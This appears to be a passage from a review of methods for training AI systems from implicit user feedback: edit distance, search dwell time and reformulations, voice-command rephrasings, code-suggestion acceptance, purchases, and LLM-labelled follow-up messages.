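The overlap reward itself added about 0.1 points of BLEU and 4.9 points of query recall. The recall gain is partly circular, because the reward was for matching query words. But copying the logged translations can't easily explain the gain, since they matched only 65.33% of query words. A separate measure also improved slightly: the number of edits needed to turn the translations into the references fell from 47.94 to 46.91 per 100 reference words.

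The reward improved some word choices in the sample translations. For a set of makeup brushes, the starting model wrote "galletas de maquillaje" (makeup biscuits), and eBay's logged translation used "pinceles" (artists' brushes). The model with the overlap reward used "brochas", the word shoppers had typed. But in the same title it translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", a charitable foundation, where the logged translation had correctly used "base". In a title for shoe boxes, it used "para" (for) from the query but left out "women". Kreutzer and colleagues did not test the new translations on shoppers, so the study doesn't establish whether people found products more easily.

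### Learning from users' edits

When the system writes a draft, users can edit it directly. How much they changed is usually measured by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, counted in letters, words or tokens (the pieces of text that language models process). Suppose an assistant ends an email with "Please do not hesitate to contact me with any questions", and the user shortens this to "Please contact me with any questions". The user has deleted four of the ten words, so the distance in words is 4, or 0.4 as a share of the draft's length.

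Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, aimed to reduce edit distance over time. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged. After a user makes substantial edits, the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone". CIPHER stores the description with the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones and adds their descriptions to the prompt. The user can also read and correct these descriptions, which would be hard with a reward model.

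Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had different hidden preferences for different kinds of document, for example a question-and-answer format for film reviews. When the model did no learning, the user changed 48,269 tokens in total in the summaries and 31,103 in the emails. The best versions of CIPHER reduced these totals to 32,974 and 8,391, cuts of 32% and 73%. Telling the model the true preferences reduced them further, to 6,573 and 1,851. Learning separate preferences for different documents was important. A method that inferred one preference from the early edits and applied it everywhere led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all.

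The evidence from people is limited. Seven evaluators from the researchers' personal networks compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those of the best rival method 73.3% of the time. Three people also edited summaries, but Gao and colleagues told them which preferences to apply. Nobody used the system for their own writing, so the results don't show that CIPHER can infer real users' preferences.

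Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, used similar tasks to retrain models. They point out that each edit can serve as training data in several ways. The model can learn to imitate the edited text. The draft and the edited text can form a preference pair, which teaches the model to favour the edited version. Or the model can be trained with reinforcement learning to minimise the edit distance, which they analysed mathematically but did not test because it was hard to implement.

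The best choice depends partly on how thoroughly users edit. Someone in a hurry may fix the greeting and leave four other problems, and a model that imitates the result will learn to reproduce them. Misra and colleagues prove a version of this under some assumptions about users. For example, if a user turns any draft into the ideal text with a probability of at least 0.3, the distribution of edited texts is at most 70% as far from the ideal distribution as the distribution of drafts was. A model trained to imitate the edited texts inherits the remaining gap. Learning from preference pairs only requires the edited text to be better than the draft, so partial editing should affect it less.

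They checked this with simulated users who applied either all of their hidden preferences (thorough users) or a random selection. The table gives the average edit distance per word of draft when thorough users tested the trained models, so lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
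| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn from preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combine both in training | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

When users only partially edited summaries, imitation barely improved on no training, as the theory suggests. Learning from preference pairs was more robust, but it made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. Combining the two methods did far better on summaries but gave almost no benefit on emails with partial edits. The last method trains several models and gradually favours whichever one users edit least. It wasn't the best in any column, but it avoided the worst failures. All of these users were also language models.

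### What real edits contain

Real users often don't edit as gradually as these simulations assume. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) studied 53,614 snapshots of changes that 1,141 developers made to AI-written code after accepting it. The developers mostly kept a piece of code nearly whole or deleted it. They abandoned 31% of the pieces within 15 minutes. In 36% of cases, the developer had written less than 5% of the final code.

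This makes edit distance much less informative than it looks. Deleting 40 tokens adds 40 to the edit distance whether the code was nonsense or needed one more fix. Some of the deleted code may have been close to working, since developers sometimes tried to adapt a piece before removing it. Other edits may not be corrections, because a developer may have been adding a feature rather than fixing the original draft. 56% of the snapshots changed what the code did, and half of the editing histories lasted longer than about 50 minutes.

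Edits can also contain correct information that the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to notes that a commercial AI system had drafted for 30,000 medical appointments. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or change that the system's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned in the recorded conversation. This edit doesn't reveal a mistake in the draft, and a model trained to imitate it may learn to invent test results.

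To test for this danger, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit AI-written hospital summaries to match summaries by clinicians, then trained three small models on the edited versions. The models' summaries shared more medical terms with the clinicians' summaries, so a measure of overlap alone would have shown an improvement. But they also contained more claims that the patients' records didn't support, and one model's score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

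Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely solved the problem. GPT-5.5 compared each edit with the patient's records and labelled it as supported or unsupported. In one check of 150 edits, its labels matched clinicians' judgements 78% of the time. The models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the gain in overlap with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they found the original model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on raw edits. For nine, the model trained on filtered edits did as well as the original or better. The edits in this experiment were partly artificial, but the 45% estimate comes from real use, so companies that train on clinicians' corrections face the same risk.

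Edit distance also ignores how much a change matters. Cutting "do not hesitate to" from an email is a four-word edit that changes only the tone. Correcting the day of a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday is a one-word edit, but the uncorrected draft could have made someone miss the meeting. A distance of zero can mean that the draft was perfect, or that the user sent it without reading it.

### Synonyms and mimicry

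Counting shared words penalises synonyms even when they are just as good. In the eBay example, preferring "candado" is reasonable because "cerradura" covers locks in general, but the score would also have penalised an exact synonym. The problem is worse in chat, because a useful answer usually has to add something the user didn't write. If someone writes that their boiler bangs when the heating comes on, the reply "It's probably limescale, and an engineer can flush it out" shares almost no words with the complaint.

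A chatbot can also raise the overlap by mimicking the user. For example, the reply "I'm sorry your boiler bangs when the heating comes on" repeats nearly all of the user's message without helping. Mimicry is a particular risk if developers reward similarity to the user's wording, as Jaques and colleagues did in some of their chatbot experiments. The risk is lower when users edit the system's text, because they have to decide to keep the system's words.

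Language models tend to mimic people. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one side of existing conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human replies had. Models trained to follow instructions generally mimicked less than models without that training, but they repeated names more often than people did. These conversations were scripted or structured, so the rates may differ in ordinary chats. But high overlap with a user's message may largely reflect a tendency the model had before anyone rewarded overlap.

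## Using what the user does next

Developers can only measure word overlap if the user has written something. Users often respond with an action instead, such as reading on, searching again, pressing Tab or buying the product. Software records these actions automatically, and some show fairly directly whether an output worked. But the same action can follow a good output or a bad one.

### Reading a page and searching again

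Search engines have used such signals the longest, starting with clicks. People tend to click results that are near the top or have attractive titles, so a click mostly shows that a result looked promising. Dwell time, the time a user spends on the page after clicking, is better evidence that the page was useful. Search engines estimate it from the gap between a click and the user's next click or query, because they can't observe reading directly. Under a common rule, a dwell time of 30 seconds or more counts as a success.

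*Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) gives an example where the rule fails. Someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", spent 36 seconds on a page, and then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The page described a 2010 accident, and the user was probably looking for one that had happened the day before. The second query is a reformulation, a new attempt to meet the same need.

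Hassan, Shi and colleagues compared these signals using about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine. At least three judges retraced each session and decided whether the first query had succeeded.

| Rule for predicting that a search succeeded | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user clicked a result | 38.9% |
| The user clicked and stayed at least 30 seconds | 56.1% |
| The user clicked and stayed at least 50 seconds | 60.6% |
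| The next query was not a reformulation | 79.2% |
| A classifier used both clicks and reformulation | 84.2% |

About 60% of the searches in this sample had failed, so a program that always predicted failure would have beaten the 30-second rule. But the comparison is biased towards reformulation. The sample contains only searches that the user followed with another query, which leaves out everyone who clicked a good result and stopped searching. In a week of logs, a third of searches had no next query. The judges could also see the next query when they decided whether the first had succeeded, so seeing a reformulation probably influenced their verdicts.

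When the program detected a reformulation, the judges considered the first search a failure 97.6% of the time. Detecting none was much weaker evidence of success, because some dissatisfied users give up or move on to something else. The judges considered only 64.8% of those searches successful.

A simple way to detect a reformulation is to look for a second query within five minutes that shares at least 35% of its words with the first. This rule agreed with the judges on 77.1% of pairs, and a trained classifier reached 87.2%. Counting shared words alone is misleading because "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words but express different needs. The classifier therefore treated "new york city" as a single unit. Someone who looks up the heights of several celebrities in a row will also type similar queries, and may be satisfied each time.

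The time limit matters because similar queries further apart in time seem to mean something different. When the second query shared a word with the first and came within five minutes, users had clicked on the first query's results 39% less often than average, but when it came later, they had clicked 29% more often than average. For example, someone who searches for children's Christmas crafts may spend ten minutes on a good page and then look for easy snowman crafts.

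Long sessions are harder to interpret. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring*, had judges label 3,000 sessions, each containing at least three different queries on related subjects. The judges thought users were struggling to find something in 36% of the sessions, exploring a subject in 40%, and exploring with some difficulty in 23%. Struggling and exploring users made almost the same number of queries (4.36 and 4.50 on average), so a reward that penalised every extra query would often penalise a search engine for getting people interested in a subject. The content of the queries was more informative, because struggling users kept returning to roughly the same words while exploring users moved further from their first query.

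### Leaving without a click

Search engineers traditionally treated abandonment, in which the user neither clicks nor searches again, as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, questioned this because a results page can answer some queries by itself. They called it good abandonment when, for example, a user reads the weather in New York on the results page and doesn't need to open a website.

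Li and colleagues sampled Google queries from the United States, Japan and China that had no click or further query within 24 hours. They estimated that an ideal results page could have answered between 19% (for computers in Japan) and 55% (for phones in the United States) of them. These are upper limits, based on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted. Google's actual results page had clearly or possibly answered 56% of these answerable queries on computers and 70% on phones.

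The problem has grown since search engines began writing answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. Summaries appeared more often for long queries and questions, so they may not have caused the whole difference. A company that used clicks on the links below a summary as its reward would train the model to leave questions partly unanswered.

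How users move around a results page can help separate good abandonment from bad. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, asked 60 people to find simple facts on a phone, such as a celebrity's hair colour, and to rate their satisfaction. They also had crowdworkers label thousands of abandoned queries from a digital assistant. A classifier that used swipes and the time each part of the page was visible distinguished good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy. Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, presumably because people stay both to read a good answer and to hunt for a missing one. People who swiped more tended to be less satisfied, but the correlations were weak (−0.15 at the strongest).

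### Reading, copying and regenerating a chatbot's answer

Chatbot answers often contain no links, so dwell time has to be measured without clicks. Chang and colleagues tracked mouse and eye movements and found that people tended to spend longer on answers they preferred and to read further into them. Mouse movements predicted preferences slightly better than gaze (62.7% accuracy compared with 60.9%), mainly because people have to scroll through long answers. For short answers, the mouse often stayed elsewhere on the screen, and gaze was more informative.

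They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and an LLM judge scored the results out of 10. Training on predictions based on mouse movements raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions based on the text alone. Training on the users' stated preferences raised it by only 0.11, but the method was slightly different because the stated preferences didn't include a level of confidence. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had improved the predictions.

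These participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so they probably read more carefully than ordinary users. The reward model also needs a recording of someone reading the answer, so unlike the reward models in earlier sections, it can't score new text.

Copying an answer is a clearer sign of approval, because people rarely copy text they have no use for. But they don't copy every answer they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as the joint result of liking the answer and happening to act on it. Suppose users like 80 of 100 answers and copy 8 of those 80. A reward model that counted all 92 uncopied answers as bad would be wrong about the 72 that users liked. Copying also depends on the task, since people have more reason to copy a cover letter than a sympathetic reply.

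Regenerating a reply (asking for another answer to the same message) usually suggests that the user was unhappy with the first one. Chai's test showed that avoiding replies that users are likely to regenerate can improve retention. But some people regenerate a good answer out of curiosity or because they want several ideas for a birthday message, so the signal is probably more reliable for factual questions than for creative writing.

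### Rephrasing or interrupting a voice command

When someone rephrases a voice command, the second version can show what the assistant should have understood. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) uses such rephrasings to correct errors in Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. If Alexa transcribes a request as "play maj and dragons", it can't find the artist. Some users give up, some ask for pop music instead, and others repeat the request more clearly until Alexa transcribes it as "play imagine dragons". The system learns from the users who succeed and applies their wording when it makes the same error with anyone's later request.

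Ponnusamy and colleagues divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They converted each request into Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of the same request counted together. They counted a session as a failure if the user interrupted with a command such as "stop", or left after Alexa had failed to handle the request, and as a success otherwise.

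From these sessions they built a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each request to each possible next one. For an original request s and a possible replacement t, the system calculates

score(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ Pₙ(t | s)

where P(success | t) is the share of occasions on which t led straight to a successful ending, and Pₙ(t | s) is the chance that a user who starts with s is at t after n more requests. The system chooses the replacement with the highest score, provided that it beats the original request's own chance of immediate success.

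Suppose 100 people say "play maj and dragons". Sixty give up and 40 try "play imagine dragons", which works for 36 of them. The replacement scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the original scores 0, so Alexa begins to replace the original request with the new one. Later users who would have given up after the same request now benefit from the corrections those 40 people made.

Annotators checked 5,679 of these replacements and judged 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests was only 55.2% accurate on the same requests, partly because its training data didn't show how often users had made each correction. It also couldn't identify requests that were best left alone. In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the replacements reduced the error rate by more than 30%. This figure seems to cover only the requests that the system rewrote. Another model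 identified the errors from the user's words and Alexa's response, so the result also depends on that model's accuracy. Three months after launch, 11.8 replacements had made things significantly better for every one that had made them significantly worse.

The system mistakenly learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for "carter four", probably because the newer album had been unavailable and people had settled for the older one. It also replaced a request for a particular playlist with "shuffle my songs". In both cases it learned what users accepted after a failure instead of what they had asked for. Ponnusamy and colleagues therefore compared each replacement's error rate with that of the original request and blocked replacements with higher error rates.

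The definition of success is also imprecise. Someone who leaves the room while the wrong song is playing counts as satisfied, whereas someone who says "stop" because the phone is ringing counts as dissatisfied. With millions of users, many of these errors will average out, but some won't. For example, people may stop a bedtime playlist early because a child has fallen asleep.

*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from Amazon, points out that once the replacements are in use, users react to them and not to their original requests. If Alexa always turns one request into another, the logs no longer show what would have happened without the change, and errors can build up. A revised method that tracks how well each replacement performs reduced errors by up to 31.22% and adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

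### Carrying out an instruction

A system that has a plan for what a person should do can compare the plan with what the person does. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) tested this in CerealBar, a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards in a 3D landscape. The system, as leader, planned a route for the human player and described it in an instruction, such as "turn left and get the two pink hearts". The player saw only the instruction and the view ahead. If they visited all the cards in the plan, the instruction had probably been clear.

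The main version of the system also used explicit feedback. After each instruction, players answered two yes-or-no questions, about whether they had followed it correctly and whether it was grammatical. If either answer was no, the instruction became a bad example for the original plan. If both were yes, it became a good example for the route the player had taken, even if that differed from the plan. For example, if the plan was to reach the pink hearts behind the player, but the player confidently followed the instruction to the ones in front, it was still a good description of how to reach those.

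Kojima and colleagues deployed the system for 14 rounds of about 100 games, retraining it after each round. Across 27,031 instructions, the share that players carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. For plans with three cards, it rose from 1.6% to 32.9%. When the researchers redeployed the original model in the last round, players completed 45.1% of its instructions, almost the same as at the start, so the gain wasn't just from players getting better at the game. Training the original model for longer on its original data raised the share only to 49.6%.

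A separate seven-round experiment tested the behavioural signal without the two questions. This version improved task completion about as much as the full system, but players were less likely to say they had been able to follow its instructions correctly. So the implicit signal was enough to teach the system to get cards collected, but explicit feedback made the instructions seem more accurate.

Players can also succeed despite a poor instruction. As training continued, the system used a smaller vocabulary and more often left out landmarks that players needed. Of 100 faulty instructions from each round, 8 were too vague in the first round and 26 in the last. Far fewer instructions were faulty by then, so the share of all instructions that were too vague rose from roughly 5% to 7%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that players may have made up for missing details by exploring. The reward is the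 same whether a player walked straight to a card or wandered around until they found it.

This signal is unusually strong because the system defines success before the player moves. Players also had a reason to cooperate, since they earned a bonus for following the guidelines. Both conditions are less common outside a game. A recipe assistant can't see whether the onions are brown, and a cook may ignore its advice because they prefer raw onions.

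### Accepting or ignoring a suggestion

Coding assistants offer suggestions while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept one by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Because a bad suggestion distracts the programmer, the model has to decide whether to suggest anything as well as what to suggest.

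In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, then the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion gives the model a higher average reward than showing nothing only if the chance of acceptance, p, is greater than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. In general, if the reward is a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b / (a + b), so a developer who considers interruptions more harmful can raise b. The reward Cursor uses in practice also depends on the size of the suggestion, which should make it harder for the model to score well by offering only trivial completions such as a closing bracket.

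Cursor uses online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on users' reactions to its current version rather than on a fixed log. The company releases a new version, collects data on it for the next training step, and repeats the process. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This avoids having to guess how users would react to the current model from their reactions to an older one, but it also means that customers are the first to see whatever each update has changed.

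The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming that programmers did a similar amount of work. The model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. If programmers had accepted 30% of the old suggestions, for instance, they would now see about 30% fewer unwanted ones. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

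Rejection is harder to log than acceptance because programmers usually just keep typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion, the system records a rejection even if the programmer meant to accept it. The rule could teach a model to prefer suggestions that people can approve quickly.

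Acceptance can also be premature. Liang and colleagues found that developers often delete accepted code within minutes. Measuring how much accepted code developers keep would catch many of these cases. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new version of its Copilot assistant. But retention takes longer to observe, so using it would slow a training cycle like Cursor's.

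### Buying a product

A purchase costs the user money, so it is more convincing evidence of interest than a click. Zhang and colleagues used purchases to train a shopping agent with a method called LOFA. Their data came from Jingyan, a conversational agent on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, and included 7,001 sessions that ended with a purchase. The model received the conversation, the shopper's profile and the products found by the search tool, and produced a ranked list of recommendations. Its reward depended on the position of the product that the shopper had actually bought:

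reward = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

The reward was 1 if the purchased product came first, 0.63 if it came second, 0.29 if it came tenth, and 0 if it wasn't in the top ten. A list in the wrong format scored −1.

In one case, a shopper had asked for a birthday present for a friend and bought a box of preserved roses. The original model recommended mostly skincare and left out the roses, while the trained model put them first. Across 698 test sessions, training on purchases raised the share in which the purchased product came first from 26.8% to 41.1%, and the share in which it appeared in the top ten from 61.0% to 85.7%. Longer lists may explain some of the top-ten gain, but they can't explain the gain in first place. The purchased product rarely appeared in positions six to ten of the original model's lists, which suggests that those lists usually stopped at about five products, and the reward never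 penalises adding another.

LOFA's second stage learns from what shoppers say in the conversation, and it raised the two figures slightly further, to 42.1% and 89.1%. The first stage, which learns from purchases alone, did little to improve how the agent handled complaints. The share of responses that resolved the shopper's concern, as judged by an LLM, rose only from about 55% to 57%.

The tests used old sessions, so they show that the model became better at predicting purchases, but not whether it would sell more or make shoppers happier. The reward also treats the purchased product as the best choice. The friend might have liked a crystal night-light just as much, but the model gets no reward for putting one first unless the roses are also on the list. Shoppers can only buy what they find, so their purchases partly depend on what the earlier agent showed them. The first stage uses only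 sessions that ended in a purchase, so it learns nothing from people who left because every recommendation was bad.

A purchase is also a late signal. It may come several messages after the recommendation that persuaded the shopper, so it is hard to tell which message to credit. It may also be unclear whether the shopper was right to buy the product until they have used it or returned it.

### The actions compared

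The table gives the time limit a study used where there was one. The other delays are rough estimates.

| Action | Likely meaning | Common misreading | Delay before it is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on a page | The page is useful | The user is still looking for the answer, or has left the page open | 30 seconds or more |
| Reformulating a search | The first results failed | The user is exploring a related subject | Up to 5 minutes |
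| Leaving without a click | The results failed | The results page had already answered the question | Up to 24 hours |
| Copying an answer | The answer is useful | Answers that nobody copied were bad | Seconds to minutes |
| Regenerating an answer | The first answer was poor | The user wants more ideas | Seconds |
| Rephrasing a voice command | The assistant misunderstood | The user has settled for something else | Up to 45 seconds per attempt |
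| Interrupting a voice assistant | It did the wrong thing | Something else needs the user's attention | Seconds to minutes |
| Carrying out an instruction as planned | The instruction was clear | The user worked out what was missing | Until the user finishes the task |
| Accepting a code suggestion | The code is useful | The user deletes it soon afterwards | Seconds |
| Ignoring a code suggestion | The code is not useful | The user is still reading it | Up to 10 seconds |
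| Buying a product | The recommendation was good | It was the best of a poor selection | Minutes to days |

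## Using language models to read feedback in follow-up messages

Follow-up messages often show why an output failed, while actions such as closing a page may show that it failed but rarely why. Someone who replies to a recipe with "I said six people, not four" has rejected the answer and explained the mistake, but the wording is too neutral for a sentiment classifier to detect much. Researchers therefore use language models to identify messages that react to the previous answer and to classify each reaction.

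*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a forerunner of these systems, a chatbot with a classifier that read each reply and estimated whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored the reply as an example of how people talk. Otherwise, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The researchers also tried having the chatbot ask whenever its confidence in its own message was low, but a mistake is much easier to recognise from a reply such as "What are you talking about?" At its best setting, the confidence method flagged nearly every message, and only 39% of the flagged messages had displeased the user.

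### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduced the scheme that Liu and colleagues later adopted. It defines feedback as a part of the user's message that refers to the model's last response, and divides it into five categories. In the examples below, a hypothetical user asked for a vegetarian lasagne for six and got a recipe for four. The last column shows how often each category appeared in real conversations.

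| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Give me a vegetarian lasagne recipe that feeds six" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "I said six people, not four" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's not what I asked for" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "How long does it go in the oven?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

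Corrections are the most informative category because they contain the fix. A rephrased request is less informative because the user asks again without commenting on the first answer. But if the second answer is better, the two answers can form a preference pair for training. Requests for clarification are ambiguous. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count them as negative because something was missing from the answer, but acknowledge that it was probably on the right track.

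The counts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 (35%) contained feedback. A second person read part of the sample, and the two agreed fairly well about which messages were feedback (kappa of 0.65). When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

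Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback has become more common as chatbots have improved. A sample of 100 conversations with Hancock's chatbot contained 11 cases of feedback, compared with about 41 per 100 in the newer collection, excluding praise. But Hancock's users were crowdworkers making small talk, so they had little reason to correct the chatbot. It made 48 errors in those 100 conversations, which means most errors drew no feedback. A message without feedback is therefore weak evidence that the answer was good.

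Estimates of how common feedback is also depend heavily on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs, and found feedback in 165 of 179 messages (92%). In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from a later version of the same collection and found feedback in only 18%. The samples differ, but the two papers also define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot was unsatisfactory. Peng and colleagues instructed their model to treat a further question as neutral unless the user is clearly pleased or displeased.

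### How well language models find it

To find feedback automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B a whole conversation and a description of the five categories, and asked it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its category. It returned 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 that the human reader had found. Its precision, the share of its findings that were correct, was 43%, and its recall, the share of the real cases it found, was about 58%. When matches also had to be in the right category, precision was 28% and recall 38%.

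Some of the errors are debatable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question. More importantly for training, Mixtral never labelled praise as criticism or criticism as praise. A developer who only needs to know whether the user was pleased can tolerate mistakes among the four negative categories.

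The categories were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked Mixtral to find any text that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate it from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched those the human reader had found. It often chose the user's opening request, which comes before there is any answer to react to. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave more than 96% of its findings the highest confidence.

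The method found 173,859 pieces of feedback across the full collection. If its precision was the same there, only about 75,000 were genuine. Negative feedback outnumbered positive by roughly 15 to 1.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples and tested it against the old one on GPT-4o-mini. When the model had to label every follow-up message in a conversation, the new prompt raised the share of messages that got exactly the right label from 22% to 49%. But the model still found only 36% of the feedback, up from 27%, and its precision fell from 76% to 61%. Newer models may do better, but datasets built in this way have missed much of the feedback and included many messages that weren't feedback.

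### Scoring messages with keywords

Training usually needs a number as well as a category. Looking for particular words takes the least computation. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, subtract 1 for negative words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and add up to 1 for positive ones such as "thanks" or "continue". They also measure how similar in meaning the follow-up message is to the user's previous message. If the similarity is below 0.2, they weaken the score, because the user has probably changed the subject. The final score always lies between −1 and 1.

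Suppose that the weakening halves the score and that "thanks" earns the full point. The user who wanted lasagne might write any of these:

| Follow-up message | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks! What salad goes with it?" | +1 | 1 |
| "Thanks. What's a good name for a greyhound?" | +1, halved for the new subject | 0.5 |
| "Thanks, but please redo it for six" | +1 − 1 | 0 |
| "This only feeds four" | no listed words | 0 |
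| "You continue to ignore the number of guests" | +1 | 1 |

The last three messages all report the same mistake, but none gets a negative score. Hancock and colleagues measured how often keywords miss complaints in practice. Their patterns for common expressions of dissatisfaction had a precision of 91% but a recall of only 27%. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples reached 84% on both. Out of 100 dissatisfied replies, the patterns would catch 27 with about three false alarms, while the classifier would catch 84 with 16 false alarms. (Its task was easier than it would be in real use, because the researchers had removed messages with a middling rating of 2 out of 5.)

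Even a crude score can be useful. Hao and colleagues use theirs to learn which of a user's stored preferences an assistant should recall, such as "show each step" for algebra. In their tests, the assistant that learned from the scores ran out of turns before finishing the task in 26.4% of sessions, compared with 44.3% for an assistant without this learning. It completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 52.0%.

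A language model played all the users, and its complaints may be worded more predictably than real people's. The researchers also varied the details of the rule and recalculated what the assistant would have learned from earlier logs. Adding unreliable negative keywords changed what it learned almost completely. Removing half of the negative keywords made no difference, and neither did changing the similarity threshold to 0.1 or 0.3. This suggests that the removed words and borderline changes of subject rarely came up in these logs, which covered difficult maths problems. The rule for changes of subject therefore remains largely untested, even though real users change the subject often.

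### Scoring messages on a five-point scale

A language model can understand "This only feeds four" without a list of words. For WildReward, Peng and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b read the user's request, the answer and the follow-up message, and label the user's satisfaction:

1. The user clearly rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error.
3. The user's attitude is neutral or unclear.
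4. The user builds on the answer with evident interest or approval.
5. The user is clearly satisfied.

The prompt restricts gpt-oss-120b to strong evidence in the user's latest message, except when that message is unclear. The model may then check the answer itself and change the label from 3 to 4 if the answer is very good, or to 1 if it is poor. Suppose the user responds to the lasagne recipe with "What about garlic bread?" The message doesn't show what they thought of the recipe, so a label of 4 would reflect gpt-oss-120b's opinion. A reward model trained on such labels learns partly from users and partly from an LLM judge.

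Peng and colleagues don't report how often the model used this exception, but other figures suggest that it may have mattered. They labelled a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages with a simpler prompt that lacked the exception, and 17% were negative and 1% positive. For the final dataset, they reclassified 12,310 unclear messages as positive because the user had sent a similar message with positive feedback within two turns. They say this enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positive examples in total. The dataset contains 186,000 examples, after they discarded those still labelled 3, so there would be about 2.4 negative examples for each positive one, compared with 17 in the first sample. Other differences between the prompts may explain part of this change, but labels based on the quality of the answer are a likely cause.

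The reward model learns the order of the four remaining labels, renumbered from 1 to 4, without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each answer, it estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is also the average label the model expects.

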